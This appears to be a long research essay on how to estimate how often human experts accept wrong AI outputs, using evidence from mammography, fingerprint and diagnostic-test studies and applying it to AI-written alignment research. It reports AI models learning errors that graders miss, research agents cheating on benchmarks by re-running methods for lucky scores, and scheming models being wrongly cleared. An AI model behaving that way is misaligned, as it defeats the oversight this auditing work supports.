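An auditor can save experts' time by giving them a sample with more wrong outputs than they would normally see. The mammography results from Evans and colleagues give some idea of how much error rates on such a sample might differ from those at work. Suppose graders behave like the radiologists in that study, and the auditor tests them on a sample in which half the outputs are wrong. At work, they grade 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

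| | Predicted from the audit | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 | 30 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2,673 | 1,980 |

The audit makes the graders look better at catching errors and worse at recognising good work. An auditor who used its rates in the formula for the share of accepted work that is wrong would get less than half the real figure. Correcting for the true share of wrong outputs does not help, because the graders' error rates have changed.

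The problem arises only when the share of wrong answers differs between the audit and the actual work. If a weak model gets 40% of its answers wrong, an audit in which 40% of the answers are wrong is realistic. But as the model improves, errors become rarer and graders become more likely to miss each one, even if the errors look the same. None of these studies measured the effect on people who grade essays, proofs or programs. Those graders have to follow an argument, and may rely less on quick impressions than someone scanning an image.

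An auditor could test a panel on several sets of outputs in which, say, 50%, 10% and 2% are wrong, and see whether its error rates change. This requires many correct outputs, since at 2% the panel has to read 4,000 outputs to see 80 wrong ones.

Inserting known cases into ordinary work avoids most of that expense, because the graders are already reading the other outputs. Suppose a team grades 1,000 outputs a day and about 50 are wrong. If the auditor adds two known errors each day, the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 5.2%, and after 40 working days the team has judged 80 known errors. The auditor should also insert some correct outputs to measure false rejections. Inserting cases would be easier here than in a hospital, where Evans and colleagues had to invent patients and protect real ones. They suggest that hospitals could make such insertions routine, as a check on both individuals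 and groups.

Blind insertion also deals with the laboratory effect, because graders use their usual tools and don't know which items are tests. A small sample still gives imprecise results. Each of the 14 radiologists read only about seven of the inserted scans, which is enough for a group average but far too few to compare one radiologist with another.

### Fingerprints and the "inconclusive" answer

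A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often partial mark left on an object, with a print from a known person. The examiner can decide that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. To check these decisions, researchers collect prints whose sources they know. They can't use a court's verdict as the answer key, because the examiner's testimony may have influenced it.

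*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large study of this kind. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Five examiners made a total of six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. When the prints came from the same finger, examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

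The low rate of false matches depends on how researchers treat inconclusive answers, which examiners gave in 455 of the 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate for prints from different fingers |
|---|---|
| Keep them in the total but don't count them as errors | 6 of 4,083, or 0.15% |
| Leave them out | 6 of 3,628, or 0.17% |
| Count them all as errors | 461 of 4,083, or 11% |

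Counting inconclusive answers as errors is too harsh if the rate is meant to describe false accusations, since an inconclusive answer does not accuse anyone. It is also unreasonable when a smudged print lacks the detail for a decision. But Dror and Scurich (2020) argue that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake when the print contains enough detail. Experts also have to judge whether a print contains enough detail.

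Inconclusive answers also affect whether the test error rate applies to real cases. Examiners who know they are being tested can answer "inconclusive" to avoid a risky decision, with little consequence. If they would have decided on the same prints at work, the test understates their error rate. Answers of "unsure" cause the same problem in audits of people grading AI work, as they did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

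The 2011 study also differed from casework in ways that could make its error rates too low or too high. The examiners were volunteers and knew they were being tested, which may have made the results look better. But the study left out laboratory safeguards, such as having a second examiner check the first one's work. When Ulery and colleagues compared different participants' answers to the same pairs, they found that a second independent examination would have caught all six false matches and most of the missed matches.

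The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2016), a panel of scientists that reviewed forensic methods, calculated that the study's false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 after allowing for sampling error. That limit does not account for any difference between how examiners behave in a test and in casework.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has tried to measure its work without that change in behaviour. Its quality staff prepare mock cases and submit them as if they were real. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers about two and a half years of this programme, with 376 latent prints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they did make other kinds of error.

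This result is encouraging, but it can't confirm the 0.1% rate from 2011. At that rate, even if all 376 comparisons had been between prints from different fingers, the expected number of false matches would be less than one. With no errors in 376 such comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval would still extend to 1%, and it would extend further if fewer of the comparisons could have produced a false match. Blind testing makes the conditions realistic, but measuring a very low error rate still takes thousands of cases.

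### Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion

Graders who check an automatic verdict see that verdict as they grade, while radiologists in the older studies mostly worked without one. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how such verdicts influence radiologists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

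| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but they still misread more than half of those cases. All three groups scored about the same when the suggestions were correct, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. An audit in which the automatic grader is nearly always right would also miss it.

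The teachers who checked EduPanel's scores seem to have been much harder to sway, perhaps because they had scored each video first. The tasks and the people also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much scoring first protects graders from being swayed. An auditor could test this by randomly assigning graders to see the automatic verdict either before or after making their own judgement.

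### Test cases that go out of date

Expectations, missing tools and visible suggestions affect examiners because of how people make judgements, so they probably affect graders of AI work too. But AI work can adapt to its graders' weaknesses, whereas tumours don't change shape because radiologists tend to overlook a certain one, and fingerprints don't change to match someone else's. A hospital can therefore insert the same 50 cancer cases into its queue for years and learn something useful each time, as long as nobody recognises them.

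A model trained on people's approval can come to make more of the errors that people miss, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Testing the graders on old errors would not have revealed the rise in false acceptances. The graders had not changed, so they would have caught the old errors about as often as before, while missing more of the new ones.

After each round of training, a developer therefore has to replace the inserted errors with wrong outputs drawn at random from the current model. This requires new reference labels and limits the method to work that someone can check. The developer should also keep the verdicts on inserted items out of the training data, or the model may learn from the audit. Keeping some old errors in the queue would help show why the false acceptance rate is rising. If graders miss more of the old errors too, they have become less careful, but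 if the increase is only in the new ones, the model's errors have become harder to see.

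## Estimating how often experts are fooled where no answer exists

Experts also judge work that nobody can check, such as an argument that a new AI model is safe to release. The developer knows how much of this work the experts accepted, but not how much of the accepted work is wrong. To estimate that share, the developer has to assume that the experts' error rates on checkable tasks still apply, and the estimate is very sensitive to that assumption.

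### Working back from the acceptance rate

Let m be the share of outputs that the experts accept, w the share of incoming outputs that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The formula that corrected METR's acceptance rates gives the share of the work that is good. The wrong share is the rest:

w = (1 − r − m) / (1 − r − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and estimates both error rates from a set of labelled outputs.

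Suppose experts accept 75% of all outputs and wrongly reject 10% of the correct ones. The table shows what this implies at different false acceptance rates.

| False acceptance rate | Wrong share of incoming work | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 15% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |

The acceptance rate is 75% in every row, so it can't be used to detect a change in the false acceptance rate. A developer who measured a false acceptance rate of 30% on checkable tasks would expect one in ten accepted outputs to be wrong. If the rate on the uncheckable work is really 60%, four in ten are wrong. Doubling the false acceptance rate quadruples the wrong share of accepted work here because the experts accept twice the share of wrong outputs, and twice as many outputs must have been wrong to begin with for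 the acceptance rate to stay at 75%.

The estimate also depends on the false rejection rate. If that rate is 20% instead of 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 30%, only 4% of the accepted work is wrong. An auditor who measured false acceptances carefully but guessed at false rejections could still badly misestimate how much accepted work is wrong.

The formula's denominator, 1 − r − a, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who accepts right and wrong work equally often. The formula gives no answer when J is 0, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude that case. As J shrinks, small mistakes in the error rates change w more. An error of five points either way in the auditor's figure for false acceptance puts w between 23% and 27% if that figure is 30%, and between 43% and 60% if it is 60%.

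The formula can produce impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether AI models recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### Borrowed error rates in a test with AI graders

An auditor can reuse a grader's error rates when the share of wrong work changes if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the verdict also depends on who wrote the output. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, and two larger models judged the answers.

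In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers were almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct. It was especially bad at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The other judge showed the same pattern.

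In mathematics, each judge's J was similar for the two models, and the differences could have been chance. Correcting with shared error rates still made the comparison worse. The models were almost equally accurate, but Gemma trailed by 4.6 points in Mistral Large's raw verdicts and by 8.9 after the correction.

Both judges were AI models, and Fiedler chose biology as an example of severe failure, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about human experts. However, the same judges graded both systems' answers to the same checkable questions, so an error rate measured on one system's answers can be wrong for another's even when the questions and judges don't change.

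### Verification bias

The way auditors choose which work to check can distort the error rates before anyone applies them elsewhere. In medicine, doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result, so researchers know little about the patients whom the test didn't flag, some of whom have the disease. Researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

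Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as people with one who had the same scan result:

- abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers;
- normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers.

The scan therefore missed about 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%, nearly five times the uncorrected figure. An auditor who mostly checks work that experts objected to will similarly underestimate how often experts are fooled, because the errors that fooled them are in the work they accepted.

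The correction works if the chance of a check depends only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that the predictive values are then unbiased. For grading, this means that the share of wrong outputs in the accepted work the auditor checked is a fair estimate of the share in the accepted work nobody checked. The method can also handle several tests, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three. An auditor with three experts could make separate estimates for the outputs that all three accepted, those that two accepted, and so on.

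Another approach is to weight each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked, so an accepted output with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten outputs. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), on algorithms that search medical records, explains that this works when, among cases with the same recorded facts, the chance of being checked does not depend on the unknown truth.

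Both approaches work only if the checks find enough missed errors. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the estimated share of missed cancers would have been 23%. With one it would have been 13%, and with none, zero. Cronin and Vickers point to a real study of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Its corrected results implied that no cancers were missed among men under 60 with very low readings. Data from a trial that took biopsies at every PSA level suggest the true number was well over 100.

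### When difficult work is also harder to check

Statisticians call labels "missing at random" if the chance of a check depends only on recorded facts, such as the test result. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) contrasts this with labels "missing not at random". Labels for AI work are probably missing not at random, because whatever prevents the auditor from checking a task often prevents the expert too. For example, neither can check a research strategy by running it, as they could a program.

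Suppose experts grade 1,000 outputs, and 400 of them can be checked. The table gives the results for those 400 and two possibilities for the other 600.

| | Checkable | Uncheckable, same error rates | Uncheckable, more convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Accepted outputs | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| Accepted but wrong | 30 | 45 | 270 |
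| False acceptance rate | 30% | 30% | 68% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the error rates carry over to the uncheckable outputs, 75 of the 750 accepted outputs (10%) are wrong. If the uncheckable errors are more convincing, 300 (40%) are wrong. These are the same two possibilities as in the first example, and the auditor would see identical data in both. Begg and Greenes's correction gives 10% either way. Weighting the checked outputs doesn't help either, because no weight can make them represent outputs that can't be checked.

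### Bounds that need no assumption about the unchecked work

The auditor can instead calculate the best and worst cases. If all 450 accepted uncheckable outputs are right, only 30 of the 750 accepted outputs are wrong, or 4%. If all 450 are wrong, 480 of the 750 are wrong, or 64%. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many of the 150 uncheckable outputs that the experts rejected are wrong, so it could be anywhere from 12% to 87%.

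These bounds are wide because most of the accepted work is uncheckable. Checking more of the checkable work would not narrow them, but adding assumptions would. For example, if accepted uncheckable work is wrong one to three times as often as accepted checkable work, then between 10% and 22% of all accepted work is wrong. Readers can then judge whether the upper limit of three times is plausible.

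It may be more useful to start from the error rate a developer can tolerate. If that rate is 20% of 750 accepted outputs, the limit is 150 errors. The checkable outputs already contain 30, so the 450 uncheckable ones can contain at most 120, or 27%. The developer then needs to know only whether the error rate among the uncheckable outputs is likely to exceed 27%.

Errors in the reference labels widen the bounds further, but the bounds can still be useful. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates the range of error rates consistent with the data when the reference test also makes mistakes. In its example, the test was worse at detecting disease than it appeared under every assumption the paper tried about how many cases the reference test misses.

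### What disagreement can show without an answer key

Two experts' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement, so an auditor can use disagreement to test whether error rates measured on checkable outputs also hold for uncheckable ones. In the example, the experts are wrong on 15% of the checkable outputs. They accept 75% of both kinds, so if both error rates held, the formula would give the same share of wrong outputs for each kind, and the experts would also be wrong on 15% of the uncheckable ones. Two such experts could disagree on at most 30% of them. If they disagree on 40%, at least one of the error rates is different for uncheckable outputs. Low disagreement would not show that the rates are the same.

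Verdict totals can also reveal errors. Corrada-Emmanuel describes 25 comparisons between chatbot answers in which GPT-4, acting as judge, declared only three ties. If eight were really ties, GPT-4 must have misjudged at least five of them, and an auditor can work this out without knowing which eight they were.

An auditor can apply this reasoning to experts by having a model argue for two incompatible answers to each question and giving the two arguments to separate groups of experts. At most one answer to each question is right. If the experts accept 75% of the arguments on each side, their false acceptance rate is at least 50%, because at most half the arguments are right, and accepting all of those would account for only two-thirds of the acceptances. This result applies to arguments the model was told to write, which may be more or less convincing than its ordinary work. None of the studies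 of human graders described so far used this method.

A different calculation applies when experts can prove the errors they find, for example by pointing to a contradiction. Suppose one expert finds 40 errors in a set of documents and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second expert found half of the errors the first one found. If the two searched independently and every error was equally easy to find, the second expert found about half of all the errors, so there are about 100. Together the two experts found 70, so they missed about 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low if some errors are harder for everyone to spot, and it leaves out errors that no expert could notice.

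### Why error rates might carry over

Part of an expert's error rate comes from the expert's own habits. A programmer who tries only simple inputs will probably do so whether or not an auditor has hidden tests, and a referee who doesn't open the cited papers will miss false citations in any field. Pay and time limits can also be the same for tasks with and without a known answer. If the auditor matches the tasks on length and field and uses outputs from the same model, many causes of error will be the same too.

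The argument is most convincing when a task can't be checked only because checking it would take too much work. Experts are no more likely to miss a gap in a proof just because nobody has had time to formalise the proof in Lean. Unformalised proofs may still contain more errors, since some may be ones that someone tried and failed to formalise.

Work whose conclusion can't be checked also usually contains parts that can be. A policy report may reach a conclusion that nobody can test, but it will include quotations, calculations and dates. An auditor can measure how many errors the experts miss in those parts while keeping the writer, reader and document the same. A reader who misses a false quotation has probably not examined the rest of the argument very closely. Catching the false quotation is much weaker evidence that the reader examined the argument well, because a reader can check every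 quotation and still accept a poor argument.

### The case against, with AI-written alignment research as the example

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that error rates carry over. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers hope to have AI agents do more and more of this research, including the research used to decide whether the next model is safe.

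The end product would be an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. Nobody can safely check this estimate by deploying the model where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the model itself. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They assume the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

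They argue that training on human approval puts research agents under optimisation pressure. This could make experts' error rates differ between checkable and uncheckable tasks, even when the same experts grade both. On checkable tasks, a developer can reward correct answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the false acceptance rate rose much less with that reward than with one that imitated human approval. On uncheckable tasks, approval may be the only reward available. Training can therefore widen the gap between the two error rates while the rate on checkable tasks stays reassuringly low.

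AI agents also make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming. Such mistakes are a good reason not to rely on error rates from reviews of human work, but a weaker reason not to rely on error rates from checkable AI work, which can contain the same strange mistakes.

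Future alignment research may also rest on concepts that people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that people would be unable to identify errors in such arguments. The effect on the false acceptance rate is less clear, because experts might trust the system's record and accept everything, or refuse to approve anything they don't understand. Their error rate on arguments they did understand would not predict which of these they would do.

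They next discuss combining results. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in five. So even an auditor who had measured exactly how often experts accept a faulty study would not know how often they accept a faulty conclusion drawn from ten studies. AI agents make shared mistakes more likely because they may have the same training and underlying model.

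Developers cannot measure how well an agent's skill on training tasks carries over to the real task if they cannot evaluate the real task. For the same reason, researchers cannot measure whether experts' error rates on tasks with known answers carry over to tasks without them.

### A study confined to measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed how well AI agents can do alignment research when success is measurable. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery of users. For each kind, the methods were scored on three to five benchmarks, and another benchmark was kept hidden from the agents.

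The top-scoring method did better than no extra training on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The best methods also improved nearly all results in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Researchers with experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

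Benchmarks decided whether a method worked, so these results can't be used to estimate how often experts would accept a bad one. Chen and colleagues say, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. An AI monitor and a second AI review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), most often by re-running an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The number of cases the monitor missed is also unknown, because the check included no planted examples of cheating.

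The study could still support an audit of experts. Before each method ran, the agent had to write a short paper describing it without any results. Experts could read a sample of these papers and predict which methods would work, and comparing their predictions with the scores would show how often they endorsed a method that failed. Because the papers are AI-written alignment research, they are closer to work that can't be checked than school mathematics or exam questions are. But they still address measurable problems, and the agents wrote them to document a method, with no reward for persuading a reader.

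### Replies to the case against

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written alignment research. They acknowledge that many errors in current systems' research are relatively easy to catch. Their examples, which include false proofs and cheating on impossible programming tasks, are all errors that somebody noticed. They predict that errors will become harder to catch as the tasks become harder to verify. That seems likely, but the size of the effect could range from trivial to disastrous.

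Another reply is that all research faces this problem. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, until later experiments contradicted them. Bowkis and colleagues use the same example and accept that repeated attempts correct many errors of judgement. But they argue that alignment is different because a developer who wrongly clears a dangerous model may not get a second attempt. Their argument is strong for the final decision to release a very capable model, but weaker for the many smaller claims leading up to it, which other researchers can test on existing models at little risk.

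Experts can also divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but some parts will still need judgement, and someone has to combine answers that may share the same flaw.

Error rates measured on checkable work may set a minimum for uncheckable work, even if they don't carry over exactly. If errors are harder to spot in uncheckable work, experts will accept a larger share of them, so a developer who already finds the measured false acceptance rate unacceptable doesn't need a better estimate. This reasoning assumes only that the rate is higher on uncheckable work, not how much higher. The assumption could be wrong where experts are warier of claims they can't verify, but they would then probably reject more correct work too, and known-good controls from the nearest checkable field might give some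 warning of this.

### Predicting the error rate on hidden answers

Auditors can partly test such estimates by treating some checkable tasks as uncheckable. The same experts would grade several kinds of work, such as programs, database queries, calculations and proofs. The auditor then predicts the false acceptance rate for one kind from the others, before looking at its labels. Repeating this for each kind shows how large the prediction errors are. If they are often 20 percentage points, an estimate for uncheckable work needs at least that margin. Small errors would be encouraging but incomplete evidence, because every kind of work in the test was checkable.

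Fiedler's comparison does this with AI judges and the answers of two models. Cronin and Vickers did something similar for verification bias. They simulated 5,000 patients whose true condition they knew, hid it for 90% of them, and tried to estimate a test's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.750. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. The correction assumes that the chance of a patient's condition being checked depends only on the test result. That was true in the simulation, but the estimates were still too imprecise to be useful in a single study. When they hid only 40% of the conditions, the range narrowed to 0.713–0.786.

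No study described so far has made such predictions across several kinds of work with the same human experts. The earlier cases can't substitute for such a study because their graders, time limits and pay differed as well as their tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of tasks for these experiments. One is work that specialists can judge easily but non-specialists cannot. The non-specialists stand in for today's experts, and the specialists supply the reference labels. The other is research completed after a model's training data ends, so the researchers know the result but the model does not. Wen, Si and colleagues already used known results to measure human judgement in a forecasting test, where experts guessed which of two published methods had performed better. A non-specialist's difficulty with a specialist's work may differ from a specialist's difficulty with a system that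 knows more than any person, so success with non-specialists would be only indirect evidence about specialists judging such a system.

### Looking for a trend as checks become more expensive

Another design orders tasks by how much work it takes to establish the right answer. In programming, the first level might be a function with a complete set of tests, followed by a change to a large project, then a design whose faults appear only after months of use. If the false acceptance rate is about the same at every level, it is more plausible that the same rate holds for work that can't be checked. If the rate rises steadily, the auditor should expect it to be higher still for that work.

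With four levels of checking cost and 80 wrong outputs at each, an auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise of six percentage points per level in how often experts are fooled. Keeping everything else the same is harder. Tasks that are expensive to check tend to be longer, and experts may get more time for them, so a trend could reflect length or time instead of cost. Extending the trend to work that nobody can check is also a guess, because the trend may change between that work and work that is very expensive to check. No study in the earlier sections used this design.

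### Paying for full checks on a random sample

If a task is uncheckable only because of the cost, a developer can pay for a few full checks on outputs chosen at random from the work in question. Suppose the experts have accepted 750 outputs and the auditor fully checks 100 of them. If 40 are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 50%, which rules out the 10% predicted from checkable tasks. Even 30 checks would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% error rate from a 10% one. With 12 of 30 wrong, the interval is 25% to 58%. To calculate the false acceptance rate, the auditor also needs a random sample of the rejected outputs.

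An auditor who samples at random can still check a larger share of suspicious outputs than of others, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did this for an AI system that writes medical answers and checks each claim against official guidelines. A second AI judge rechecked 300 claims that the system had accepted and disputed 11. A practising internist reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289 without seeing any AI verdicts.

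The internist found 3 of the 11 disputed claims wrong (27.3%) and 2 of the 89 others (2.2%). Disputed claims made up 11% of the review but less than 4% of the 300, so the researchers weighted the two groups:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%.

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. Without weights, the estimate would have been 5%. The method worked at a small scale and showed that disagreement between AI judges is a good guide to where errors are. But it measured the system's errors against one physician's verdicts, so any error the physician also missed would have lowered the estimate. Checking the physician would require another source, such as a second specialist who compares each claim with the exact text of the guideline.

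A small set of full checks can also be combined with the experts' verdicts on everything else. In the method that Fiedler found most reliable, PPI++,

share right = share right in the sample + λ × (acceptance rate for all the work − acceptance rate in the sample).

The number λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth. If they barely do, λ is near zero and the estimate relies on the full checks. In the biology example, the method correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The method also needs labels for each system's own work, which borrowed error rates were supposed to make unnecessary.

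Full checks provide no information about tasks for which no label can be obtained, such as judging whether a future model will scheme in a situation that no test can safely reproduce. For those tasks, the auditor has only bounds, predictions from neighbouring tasks and whatever can be learned from disagreement.

### Repeating the audit as the model is trained

If Bowkis and colleagues are right about optimisation pressure, the gap in false acceptance rates between tasks that take little work to check and tasks that take a lot should grow during training. An auditor can test this by measuring both rates after each round, with the same experts and newly drawn wrong outputs. A gap that stayed constant over many rounds would be evidence against their argument. Wen and colleagues measured error rates only before and after training, and did not track this gap.

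The developer must also keep the audited tasks out of training. A model trained on their correct answers would make fewer or different errors on them, so the tasks would no longer resemble the uncheckable work. Using audit results to choose between models has a similar but milder effect. Chen and colleagues prevented their agents from accessing the hidden benchmark's data, but used its scores to pick which leading method to test further. They therefore treat Petri, which they didn't use to make that choice, as the real test.

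Keeping individual tasks out of training may not be enough. If a developer rewards correct programs, the model's remaining programming errors will be ones that tests missed, even on new problems, while its errors in strategy or safety arguments will have been screened only by human approval. To imitate that second case more closely, the developer could train a copy of the model on approval alone for a whole family of checkable tasks. The auditor would then use the reference labels to measure how often experts had accepted wrong work. Wen and colleagues did roughly this with small models, a flawed training set-up for the reading task, and graders who had minutes for each item. A version with a current model and specialists working at their normal pace would come much closer to the conditions under which experts would judge AI-written alignment research.
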